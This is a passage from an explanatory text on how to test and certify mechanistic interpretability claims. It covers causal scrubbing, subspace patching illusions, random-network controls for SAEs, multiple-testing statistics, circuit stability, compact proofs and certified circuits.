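An interchange intervention usually tests whether a change has the predicted effect. Causal scrubbing tests whether changes that shouldn't matter really don't. Its authors, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, wanted a number for how well a whole hypothesis explains a behaviour, including what information each part of the model carries and how the parts combine. They published it in 2022, and the procedure is roughly this:

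1. State which parts of the model matter for the behaviour and what each one computes.
2. For each of these parts, find other inputs on which, according to the hypothesis, it would have the same value.
3. Replace the part's activation with its activation on a random one of those inputs. For parts that the hypothesis calls irrelevant, use any random input.
4. Measure how much of the model's performance survives all the replacements together.

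A common score sets the original model's performance at 100 per cent and the performance with completely random replacements at 0.

Suppose the hypothesis is that the node in the adding model holds the sum of the first two numbers. On input (1, 2, 3), we can then replace the node's activation with the one from (0, 3, 9), because 0 + 3 = 1 + 2, and the output should stay at 6. If the node instead holds the sum of the last two numbers, the output changes to 1 + (3 + 9) = 13, and the hypothesis fails. If the hypothesis leaves out an interaction between parts of the model, the output is also likely to change, because separate parts get separate random inputs.

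In *Causal Scrubbing*, Redwood Research applies the method to a small language model that repeats earlier patterns. After seeing "Kristi gave" once, such a model tends to predict "gave" after the next "Kristi". According to the reading notes *Causal Scrubbing, 2022*, the researchers' first hypothesis recovered only 35 per cent of the model's performance. It recovered 86 per cent after revisions that included letting the attention step compare three consecutive tokens instead of one. The first hypothesis was partly right, since the model does look back for an earlier occurrence of the current token, but it left out most of what made the model perform well.

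A vague hypothesis can also get a high score. For example, the hypothesis that the output depends on the whole input allows no replacements, so it scores 100 per cent without explaining anything. A high score is impressive only when the hypothesis permits many replacements. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues later showed that scrubbing, ablation, patching and steering can be described as forms of causal abstraction, so objections to how an alignment is chosen can apply to more than one of these methods.

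### Patches that wake a dormant pathway

A single component usually carries many kinds of information, and researchers often want to swap only one of them. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activation space after which a few coordinates should play the role of one variable in a hypothesized algorithm. Training adjusts the rotation to make swapping those coordinates produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

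In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov and colleagues objected that the swaps can produce those outputs through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. They describe a combination of two directions, one that correlates with the property but is disconnected from the output, and another that is connected to the output but dormant, meaning that it hardly varies on real inputs.

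Suppose, for example, that a component has the activation (u, d). On real inputs, u is 1 if the user is Russian and −1 otherwise, but nothing later in the model uses u. The model adds d to its score for replying in Russian, but d is always 0 on real inputs. The component therefore has no effect on the choice of language on real inputs.

Next, we patch only the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2, from a Russian speaker's activation, (1, 0), into another user's, (−1, 0). The Russian speaker's coordinate along the diagonal is 1/√2 and the other user's is −1/√2, so the patch adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1). The result is (0, 1), so the dormant second number is now 1. The model's score for Russian rises, just as it would if the diagonal were the model's "Russian speaker" direction.

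Patching the whole component exposes the problem, because it changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0), which has no effect on the score. A researcher can also check whether (0, 1) resembles any activation that real inputs produce. A larger subspace doesn't help, because it has the same fault if the added directions barely vary on the data.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the core of this objection. They argue that the formal definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the illusions found in practice are artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. The reply is a good reason not to dismiss every learned subspace that fits the definition, but it doesn't rule out the possibility shown by the small example. A subspace patch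 is therefore much stronger evidence of use if patching the whole component also has the predicted effect.

### Maps that can match any algorithm

A rotation is a restricted kind of map from activations to variables. The theory of causal abstraction also allows non-linear maps, which can bend and rearrange the activation space in any reversible way. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. Their theorem assumes that:

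- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can;
- no two inputs produce the same activation at any layer;
- every output is reachable from some activation at every layer;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to pair with the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

Since every input has its own activation, a complicated enough map can work like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activation, computes the value the algorithm's variable would have, and stores that value in the coordinates reserved for it. After a swap, the reverse map only has to return some activation that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. Because the map itself carries out the algorithm, the match doesn't show how the network solves the task.

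The experiments also included networks that couldn't do the task at all. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models on completing sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm first works out the order of the names, then uses it to choose "Juana". Only the two largest models tested, with 160 and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. With a non-linear map, the algorithm matched randomly initialised models of every size with 100 per cent interchange accuracy.

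Sutter and colleagues offer a partial reply to their own theorem. The proof shows only that a perfect map exists, and they describe such a map as a form of extreme overfitting that may be impossible to learn from limited data and may fail on new inputs. This reply is weaker against the experiments, which measured accuracy on test examples not used to train the map. But those examples had the same structure as the training data, so the results don't show that the map would work on other kinds of sentences.

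Another reply is to allow only linear maps. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly 100 per cent throughout training, even though the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only as the model learned the task, so their success depends on something the model acquired in training. However, a linear map will miss any variable that the network represents non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* cites small networks with such representations, but as of August 2025 it reported no known case of a causal variable represented this way in a pretrained language model.

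Even linear maps can mislead if they are more flexible than a rotation. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some of these maps link causally unrelated features to imitate the variable in the hypothesis. In one of its tasks, the map makes the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb is singular or plural. The paper doesn't recommend giving up flexible maps, because rotations fail on some harder tasks, but it does recommend checking whether an apparent pathway is spurious. One useful control is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the map scores just as well there, the match isn't evidence of anything the model learned.

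### Steering with an edited explanation

An NLA's reconstructor turns text into an activation, so a researcher can edit a description and steer the model with the difference between the activations reconstructed from the original and edited versions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tried this on a rhyme. They asked Opus 4.6 for a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit.

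They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two reconstructions, Δ, to the model's activation at the line break only. At strengths of α = 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

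This result shows that a direction built from the description can change the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the model was using a plan to end the line with "rabbit". The edit put the word "mouse" into the description, so Δ may simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction, instead of adding Δ to it. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, possibly because the plan is spread over several tokens, matters more at another layer, or is reconstructed too inaccurately. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

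Their second experiment avoids the problem of the repeated word. The system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number, though without the formula it always gave an odd one. The researchers edited the NLA's descriptions at the last character of the formula's closing tag, changing "reward" to "penalty" so that "even is rewarded" became "even is penalized". They then steered the model at that token, using the average of the resulting directions from five descriptions.

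The edit made odd answers much more common, and increased them more than a random direction did. Every answer was still a number. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the desired answer, so the change is hard to explain as a general push towards the words in the edited text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captures how the model interprets the situation before it chooses a number.

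The experiment is evidence that information about the reward affects the model's answers, but it doesn't establish that the model now treats even numbers as penalised. Steering might just have weakened the effect of the formula, in which case the model would also give odd numbers, because it would go back to doing what the user asked. Asking the model for any number, odd or even, would distinguish the two explanations. If the model treats even numbers as penalised, it should still favour odd ones, whereas if the formula's effect is weaker, it should give the same mix of answers as it does without the formula.

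Small changes to the prompt, including to the size of the reward, also affected how often Opus 4.6 chose even numbers, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the effect through Anthropic's public interface.

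## Whether another analyst would find the same thing

Anthropic's researchers would presumably see the even-number effect again if they reran their code on the same prompts, but small changes to the prompt altered it. When people say that a finding holds up, they may mean any of these properties:

- Repeatability: the same data, code and settings give the same result.
- Stability: the result survives a new random seed, a new sample of inputs or another reasonable choice of settings.
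- Identifiability: the evidence admits only one explanation, up to harmless rewording.

A finding can be repeatable and stable without being identifiable. Take a small hand-built network with two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1. It has to answer "true" when exactly one of them is 1, a function called exclusive or (XOR). Its four hidden units compute

a = max(0, x − y), b = max(0, y − x), c = max(0, x + y), d = max(0, x + y − 1),

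and it answers "true" when a + b + c − 2d is above 0.5.

| x, y | a + b | c − 2d | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | true |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | true |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |

One analyst deletes c and d, sees that the network still answers correctly, and concludes that it computes "x without y, or y without x". Another deletes a and b, gets the same perfect score, and concludes that it computes "at least one input, but not both". Each will reach the same conclusion on every rerun, even with a little noise added to the inputs. Both explanations pass this test, so it doesn't identify either one. A stricter test would be for each analyst to switch off only the circuit they had found. The network would still solve XOR, so neither circuit can be the whole mechanism.

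### Counting the explanations of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looks for this problem in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They started with circuits, running every possible sub-network on its own and keeping those that reproduced XOR perfectly. They then went through each circuit layer by layer and listed every consistent way to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. This count leaves out trivial variants that only swap the names of 0 and 1.

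They also worked in the opposite direction, from an algorithm to the network. They wrote down two formulas for XOR, looked for neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate values, and tested every placement with interchange interventions. They found 159 distinct placements with perfect accuracy, including some for each formula. They tested only two of the 56 formulas available, so the full number is probably higher.

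As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit-based explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

It is unclear how far these counts generalize to language models, because nobody can enumerate a language model's circuits. But Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should have to show why.

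They also consider the reply that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions, and physicists accept both. Several explanations of a network might likewise each be good enough for predicting or controlling it.

This is a good reply as long as the explanations agree on the prediction someone needs. In the hand-built network, both analysts correctly predict every answer. But the analyst who credits a and b would expect the network to fail on (1, 0) once a is deleted. It doesn't fail, because c still brings the total to 1. An auditor who wants to remove a dangerous behaviour from a model depends on predictions about what such deletions will do. Choosing the simplest explanation wouldn't resolve the disagreement either, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different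 account.

### Controls on random networks

Untrained networks are also a useful control for methods other than the maps used in causal abstraction. Adebayo and colleagues used them in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), and researchers have more recently applied the same control to SAEs.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. AI models labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model but were further apart for small models. The scores fell almost to chance only in a further control, where the model received a token such as "vodka" as a different random list of numbers each time it occurred.

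That control suggests that an SAE can recognise "vodka" in an ordinary random network because the word always enters as the same list of numbers, which the random layers turn into a still recognisable activation. The label "the word vodka" is then true of the feature and deserves a high score. But the feature reflects the input text and the network's design rather than anything learned in training.

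Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models, as expected if features there are more abstract, while features in the random models tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens.

If labels for an SAE trained on a random network also score highly on average, a high average score doesn't show that an SAE has found something the model learned. The individual labels may still be accurate, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models. A positive result on a random network is a stronger objection when the claim is about how a model performs a task, as it was for the non-linear maps that also fitted untrained Pythia models.

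### Random dictionaries and new seeds

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the model. They trained SAEs on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B while holding some of the SAE's weights at or near random values. In the version that came closest to an ordinary SAE, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This version scored 0.87 for label accuracy, while an ordinary SAE scored 0.90. Their respective scores were 0.69 and 0.72 for predicting a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 and 0.72 for editing facts.

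The limit of 0.8 leaves more room for learning than it may seem to. If r is the random starting direction and t is a useful direction at right angles to it, then 0.8r + 0.6t is within the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with t. Completely frozen directions are a stricter control, and they did worse. They explained 58 per cent of the variance in one SAE design, compared with 85 per cent for ordinary training, and scored about 0.6 on the editing test. In one setting, though, they matched an ordinary SAE at predicting concepts, with both scoring 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of the usual tests, not as a verdict on SAEs.

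Two analysts who train ordinary SAEs on the same model and data, but with different random seeds, also get different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30 per cent of the features recurred across seeds. ReLU SAEs were more stable than the newer TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, but not a complete list of the features the model really uses.

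A design can be more stable without being more accurate. Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. TopK did best, recovering 43 per cent of the features. Three other designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them common, though they explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Features that recur across seeds might likewise be the ones common in the text, which would make them easy to find but not necessarily important.

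A feature that appears in one SAE but not in a second isn't necessarily an error, since the second SAE may have split it or absorbed it into narrower features. But a claim that the model "has a Russian-speaker feature" is then partly a claim about the training run that produced the first SAE.

### Searching through thousands of features

Suppose an analyst has 10,000 features and tests each one for a link with Russian speakers. The p-value of a link is the probability of seeing one at least as strong if no real link exists. If the analyst accepts every feature with a p-value below 0.01, and no feature is really linked to Russian speakers, about 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 features will pass. Many of the 100 may get convincing labels, because people and language models easily see a theme in a few examples.

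The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the new threshold is 0.01 / 10,000 = 0.000001, which keeps the probability of even one false positive at or below 1 per cent. With this stricter threshold, the analyst will also miss many weak but real links.

Held-out confirmation is less wasteful. The analyst searches for candidates in half of the conversations and tests only those on the other half. About one in 100 false candidates will pass again at a threshold of 0.01, and a Bonferroni correction for 100 tests lowers the threshold only to 0.0001. The second test protects against chance findings but not against a flaw that both halves share, such as Russian speakers mentioning Moscow often.

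An analyst can also construct a null distribution, the range of scores that occur when there is nothing to find. The analyst shuffles the labels "Russian speaker" and "other" among the conversations, records the best score among the 10,000 features, and repeats this 1,000 times. If five of the 1,000 recorded scores equal or exceed the best score on the real labels, the p-value is (5 + 1) / (1,000 + 1), or about 0.006. This p-value needs no further correction for testing 10,000 features, because each recorded score is also the best of 10,000.

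Even a real effect needs a confidence interval, which shows how precisely the analyst has measured it. The sarcasm claim near the start required a probe to label 85 per cent of restaurant reviews correctly. A probe that gets 170 out of 200 right reaches this figure, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 80 to 90 per cent. With 1,700 out of 2,000, the interval runs from about 83 to 87 per cent. Neither interval accounts for how the result might change with a different seed or a different kind of review.

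### Testing a circuit against chance

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applied such methods to six published circuits. Researchers had built two of them into artificial models and found the other four in trained transformers. Two of these four came from GPT-2 small. One completes sentences like "John gave an apple to" with the right name, and the other completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

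To see whether a circuit was better than chance, they drew 100 random circuits by tracing random paths from the model's input to its output. They then tested whether the published circuit had at least a 90 per cent chance of being more faithful than a random one, with a significance threshold of 0.05. A circuit passes only if it beats at least 96 of the 100. Both GPT-2 circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90 per cent of the model.

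They also tested whether each circuit contained unnecessary connections. To estimate how much the output changes when a connection that does nothing is removed, they added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those paths. An original connection counted as unnecessary if removing it changed the output no more than that. They used the Bonferroni correction because each circuit has many connections. By this test, about half of the connections in the year circuit and about a fifth of those in the name circuit were unnecessary.

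Three stricter tests compared the circuits with an ideal circuit, which would perform as well as the model, leave no information about the task in the rest of the model, and have no unnecessary connections. The two artificial circuits passed all three tests, and the two GPT-2 circuits failed all three. Shi and colleagues conclude that the published circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random.

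In the first two of these tests, a pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because a circuit passes when the data show no departure from the ideal. Almost any circuit would pass if it were tested on few enough examples. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often their tests miss a real departure.

### How much circuits vary

A circuit can beat every random rival and still look different when someone searches again. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this with the bootstrap. They drew a new dataset from the original one at random, so that some sentences appeared several times and others not at all, and repeated the whole search. They did this 100 times and compared the circuits with the Jaccard index,

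J = (connections in both circuits) / (connections in at least one).

The average over three models and three tasks was 0.56. At that value, two circuits of equal size share about 72 per cent of their connections.

The choice of settings could matter much more. On the year task, the researchers changed how the search averaged its scores and what it put in place of removed activations. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, one combination of settings gave a circuit with 28 connections and another gave one with 10. Their Jaccard index was 0.086, which implies three shared connections. The circuits disagreed with the full model on 19 and 20 per cent of inputs, so this error rate gives little reason to prefer either.

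Méloux and colleagues caution that such instability doesn't prove that the circuit is unidentifiable. Small samples and approximate scores also make results vary, and better methods could reduce that variation. An unidentifiable circuit would remain so even with unlimited data.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) showed that some of the variation is avoidable. The usual method changes the input from one sentence to another in small steps, then multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an activation. Suppose the activation stays at 0 during the first of two steps and rises to 2 during the second, while the gradient is 1 in the first step and 3 in the second. The average gradient and the total change are both 2, so the usual score is 2 × 2 = 4. Wu and colleagues instead multiply each step's gradient by the change in that step and add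 the results, which gives 1 × 0 + 3 × 2 = 6. This ignores the gradient from any step in which the activation doesn't change. Circuits found this way from different samples of 1,000 sentences overlapped at least as much as those from the usual method, and often more.

Wording still affected the circuits even with better scoring. Wu and colleagues computed a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement sentences in GPT-2 small. The sentence patterns fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Méloux and colleagues had found that paraphrasing changed circuits fairly little, with an average Jaccard index of 0.80, but they computed each circuit from a whole dataset and did not paraphrase the agreement sentences. Since a task can be worded in countless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find one circuit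 that covers all of it. A claim about "the agreement circuit" should therefore name the sentence patterns tested.

Some variation is only an artefact of the score. Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness as

U = |1 − Q_circuit / Q_model|,

where Q is the change in the output when the input changes from one sentence to the other. If Q is 0.8 for the model and 0.6 for the circuit, U is 0.25. If Q is 0.01 for the model and 0.21 for the circuit, the gap is the same 0.2 but U is 20. They found values of about this size in real data, usually on sentences where the model's own response was close to zero.

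### What a claim should report

For the Russian-speaker feature, a minimal report might look like this, with invented figures:

- Baseline: the feature identifies Russian speakers in 88 per cent of new conversations, and a classifier that only counts words manages 79 per cent.
- Null: with shuffled labels, the best of 10,000 features reaches 61 per cent in 95 out of 100 shuffles or fewer. With a randomly initialised model, the best feature reaches 74 per cent.
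- Spread: a matching feature appears in seven of ten SAEs trained with different seeds, and its accuracy ranges from 83 to 90 per cent.
- Range of inputs: the conversations are in English and concern food or travel. On technical questions, accuracy falls to 70 per cent.
- Failed attempts: the analyst searched six layers and found the feature in two.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit result stable only if the average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Their own average was 0.56. Resampling covers only the changes that someone tried, whereas a certificate would cover every change within a stated range.

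Failed attempts are the easiest thing to leave out of a paper, because it can seem complete without them. But an analyst who tries 20 independent settings at a significance threshold of 0.05 has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false positive, and readers who learn only about the setting that worked can't correct for the other 19.

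## What can be proved about an explanation

Suppose an auditor compares a circuit with the full model on 1,000 random inputs and finds no disagreement. The auditor can then be 95 per cent confident that the two disagree on fewer than 0.3 per cent of inputs from the same source. If there are 16 million possible inputs, the two could still disagree on nearly 50,000 of them, and the auditor would not know which ones. A certificate is a machine-checkable proof that a stated bound or property holds over a stated set of inputs or changes, including those nobody tested.

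Certificates also require less trust. Readers of a sampled test have to believe that its author drew the sample fairly and reported every result. Someone who distrusts the author of a certificate can read the general argument, rerun the computation on the model's weights and see whether the same number comes out. It makes no difference how the author found the proof. (A reader without the weights would need a cryptographic proof that the author ran the computation correctly.)

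### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a model reduces the computation needed to prove how well it performs. They trained 151 transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one attention layer, no MLP and 8,320 weights. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to run a model on all of them.

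Their proofs have two parts:

- A program C takes a model's weights and returns a number.
- A mathematical argument shows that, whatever the weights, this number is never higher than the model's accuracy over all the inputs.

Running C on a trained model therefore gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The explanation of the mechanism only helps the researcher design C. If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee is weaker than necessary but still true.

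The longest proof needs no explanation of the model, because C runs the model on every input and counts the right answers. To shorten the proof, Gross and colleagues worked out how the model finds the largest number. The model gives a number n about 3.4 times as much attention as n − 1, and it copies whatever it attends to. On the input (5, 12, 60, 33), nearly all the attention goes to the 60.

The second proof uses the separation between attending and copying to skip most inputs. If the model is right when the 5 and the 12 are both replaced by 5s, and right when they are both replaced by 12s, it must also be right with one of each, because the mixture lies between those two cases. C therefore has to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The third proof describes attention mainly by the size of each number and assumes the worst about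 whatever this description leaves out, so it doesn't need to go through every combination of three numbers.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷, about 141 trillion |
| Check inputs with up to three different numbers | 95.31% | 2²⁵, about 34 million |
| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | 2²¹, about 2 million |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The third takes 16 times fewer operations than the second, but it guarantees only 70 per cent accuracy for models that are almost always right.

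The guarantee weakens because the explanation doesn't cover every part of the model. For each part it leaves out, a proof has to assume the worst possible value, rather than zero or an average. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation.

This can greatly exaggerate the damage when two parts depend on the same quantity. Suppose one part adds 10y to the score for the right answer and another adds −10y + z, where y is 0 or 1 and z is −1 or 1. Together they add z, which is never below −1. If C takes each part's minimum separately, it gets 0 for the first (at y = 0) and −11 for the second (at y = 1), for a total of −11, which no input can produce. Moving the second part's average, −10y, to the first part before taking the minimums gives the correct answer, −1. Without this rearrangement, the third proof would guarantee only 35 per cent.

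Models whose attention was closer to the simple description tended to get tighter bounds from proofs of the same length. The tightness of the bound can therefore measure an explanation's faithfulness, which in this section means how accurately it describes the model's process.

Small unexplained errors are a bigger obstacle in deeper models. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together. Gross and colleagues found that the error was small when they simplified the finished product, but when they simplified each matrix first, the proof had to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. If each layer of a model could at worst double the error it receives, a proof covering 20 layers would have to allow for an error about a million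 times the original, even if the real errors mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel.

They repeated the work on 604 more models with other sequence lengths, but none of these models had an MLP. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade any causal explanation of a model, including those found by other methods. A researcher turns the explanation into a verifier program, then measures how tight the resulting bound is and how much computation the proof takes.

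### Circuits that hold over a region

Circuit searches usually compare the circuit with the model on a finite set of examples, and a tiny change to one of these examples may be enough to break the agreement. In February 2026, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, presented searches that rule this out for a whole region of inputs. For a network G and a circuit C, their first guarantee is

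|G(z) − C(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in the region Z,

where everything outside the circuit stays at a fixed value, such as zero. In their experiments, Z contains every image that differs from one of three sample images by at most a small amount ε at each pixel.

Hadad and colleagues get the proof from a neural network verifier, a program that checks whether any input in a region can produce a forbidden output. It calculates limits on the values that each part of the network can take, and splits the problem into smaller cases when those limits are too loose. Verifiers normally examine one network, so they combine the circuit and the full network into a single network that gives both the same input, and they forbid any gap larger than δ between the two outputs. For example, if the full network computes 3u + 0.5v and the circuit keeps only 3u, the gap is 0.5v. If v stays between 0 and 2 throughout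 the region, the gap can't exceed 1.

The search starts with the whole network and tries to remove one part at a time. It removes a part only if the verifier proves that the circuit still meets the guarantee without it. The table compares these circuits with those found by the same search when it uses only the sample images.

| Images | Parts in the network | Average circuit size, samples only | Samples-only circuits that meet the guarantee | Average circuit size, verified | Time per verified circuit |
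|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runways | 8 filters | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Verified circuits all meet the guarantee by construction, so the interesting result is how few extra parts they need. The number stays low only when the region is small. When Hadad and colleagues raised ε from 0.01 to 0.05 for the digits, the average verified circuit grew to 29 of the 31 neurons, too many for the circuit to explain much. The networks are also tiny; the largest, for traffic signs, has about 270,000 weights.

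A second guarantee covers the values that researchers substitute for the parts outside the circuit. Hadad and colleagues require the circuit to match the model for every set of values that those parts could have when the input comes from the region. Only 33 to 63 per cent of the circuits found by substituting zeros or averages passed, depending on the images. Verified circuits again met the requirement and were about the same size.

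The third guarantee is minimality, which can mean four things. In a toy example, the inputs x and y are each 0 or 1, and the network combines six parts with XOR: p₁ = y, p₂ = p₃ = x, p₄ = p₅ = x XOR y, and p₆ = 0. The repeated parts cancel, so the output is y.

| Guarantee | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one part is essential | p₁ to p₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks the circuit | p₁, p₂, p₃ |
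| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | p₂, p₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | p₁ |

The third circuit in the table computes y as x XOR (x XOR y), while the fourth reads y directly. Nothing can be removed from either, so proving that an explanation is subset-minimal doesn't prove that it is unique.

A search that removes one part at a time can get stuck at a circuit of p₁, p₂ and p₃, even though p₁ works alone. Adding a part can break a circuit, and p₁ with p₂ doesn't work, so p₂ and p₃ have to be removed together. Hadad and colleagues prove that the search always ends at a subset-minimal circuit under a combined input and patching guarantee, provided the patching range includes the input region and any mixture of values that the parts can take separately also counts as possible.

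### Circuits that survive changes to the dataset

A verified circuit may still depend on the examples the researcher started with. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, also from February 2026, address this problem with a method that works with any circuit search:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with probability p, and run the search on what remains.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times, and count how often each component appears in the circuit.
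3. Include a component if its share of the votes is reliably above a threshold τ, and exclude it if the share of votes against it is. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the final circuit.

The guarantee covers up to r edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋.

With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes all r edited examples, and the search then runs on the same data as it would without the edits. The edits can therefore change a component's vote share by at most 1 − pʳ. A share above τ stays above one half as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 0.5, and solving for r gives the formula. For image models, Anani and colleagues use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1.

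The paper describes the certified circuit as provably unchanged by such edits, but its proof establishes only that each certified component keeps its majority. With the paper's image settings, one edit could reduce a component's share from 96 to 56 per cent. The component would keep its majority, but the procedure would abstain and drop it from the circuit. The proof also depends on random sampling, so it holds with 99.9 per cent confidence.

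Because the method treats the search as a black box, it works on much larger models than a verifier can handle, including the image model ResNet-101 and GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters. On GPT-2 small, the certified circuit for completing names matched the ordinary circuit's perfect accuracy with 58 per cent fewer connections. The guarantees for language tasks cover between 8 and 59 edits. The guarantees covering the most edits come from deleting 99 per cent of the examples, which would leave each run with an average of one of the 100 prompts that Anani and colleagues describe.

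On ResNet-101, certified circuits for single classes, such as crocodiles, reached 95 per cent accuracy on ImageNet photographs, compared with 83 per cent for ordinary circuits and 78 per cent for the full model. Anani and colleagues attribute the gain to removing components that respond to misleading cues, such as the wrist in a picture of a watch. But they test each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100 per cent. This may partly explain why, on a set of unusually difficult photographs, the certified circuits scored 94 per cent and the full model 7 per cent.

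### How hard it is to find a circuit

Merry and colleagues' count of sub-networks showed that even a toy network has too many combinations to try them all. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines whether a cleverer method could find circuits efficiently. It defines many versions of the circuit-finding problem for MLPs and proves that many are intractable, meaning that under standard assumptions no algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. An earlier paper, *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023), proves that a related task can't be reliably approximated.

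Weaker goals can take far fewer checks. A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in a number of checks that grows with the logarithm of the network's size. For the photograph network's 72 filters, that is about seven checks, compared with 72 for one pass through the filters and up to 2,628 for repeated passes to reach a locally minimal circuit. But a quasi-minimal circuit may contain only one essential part.

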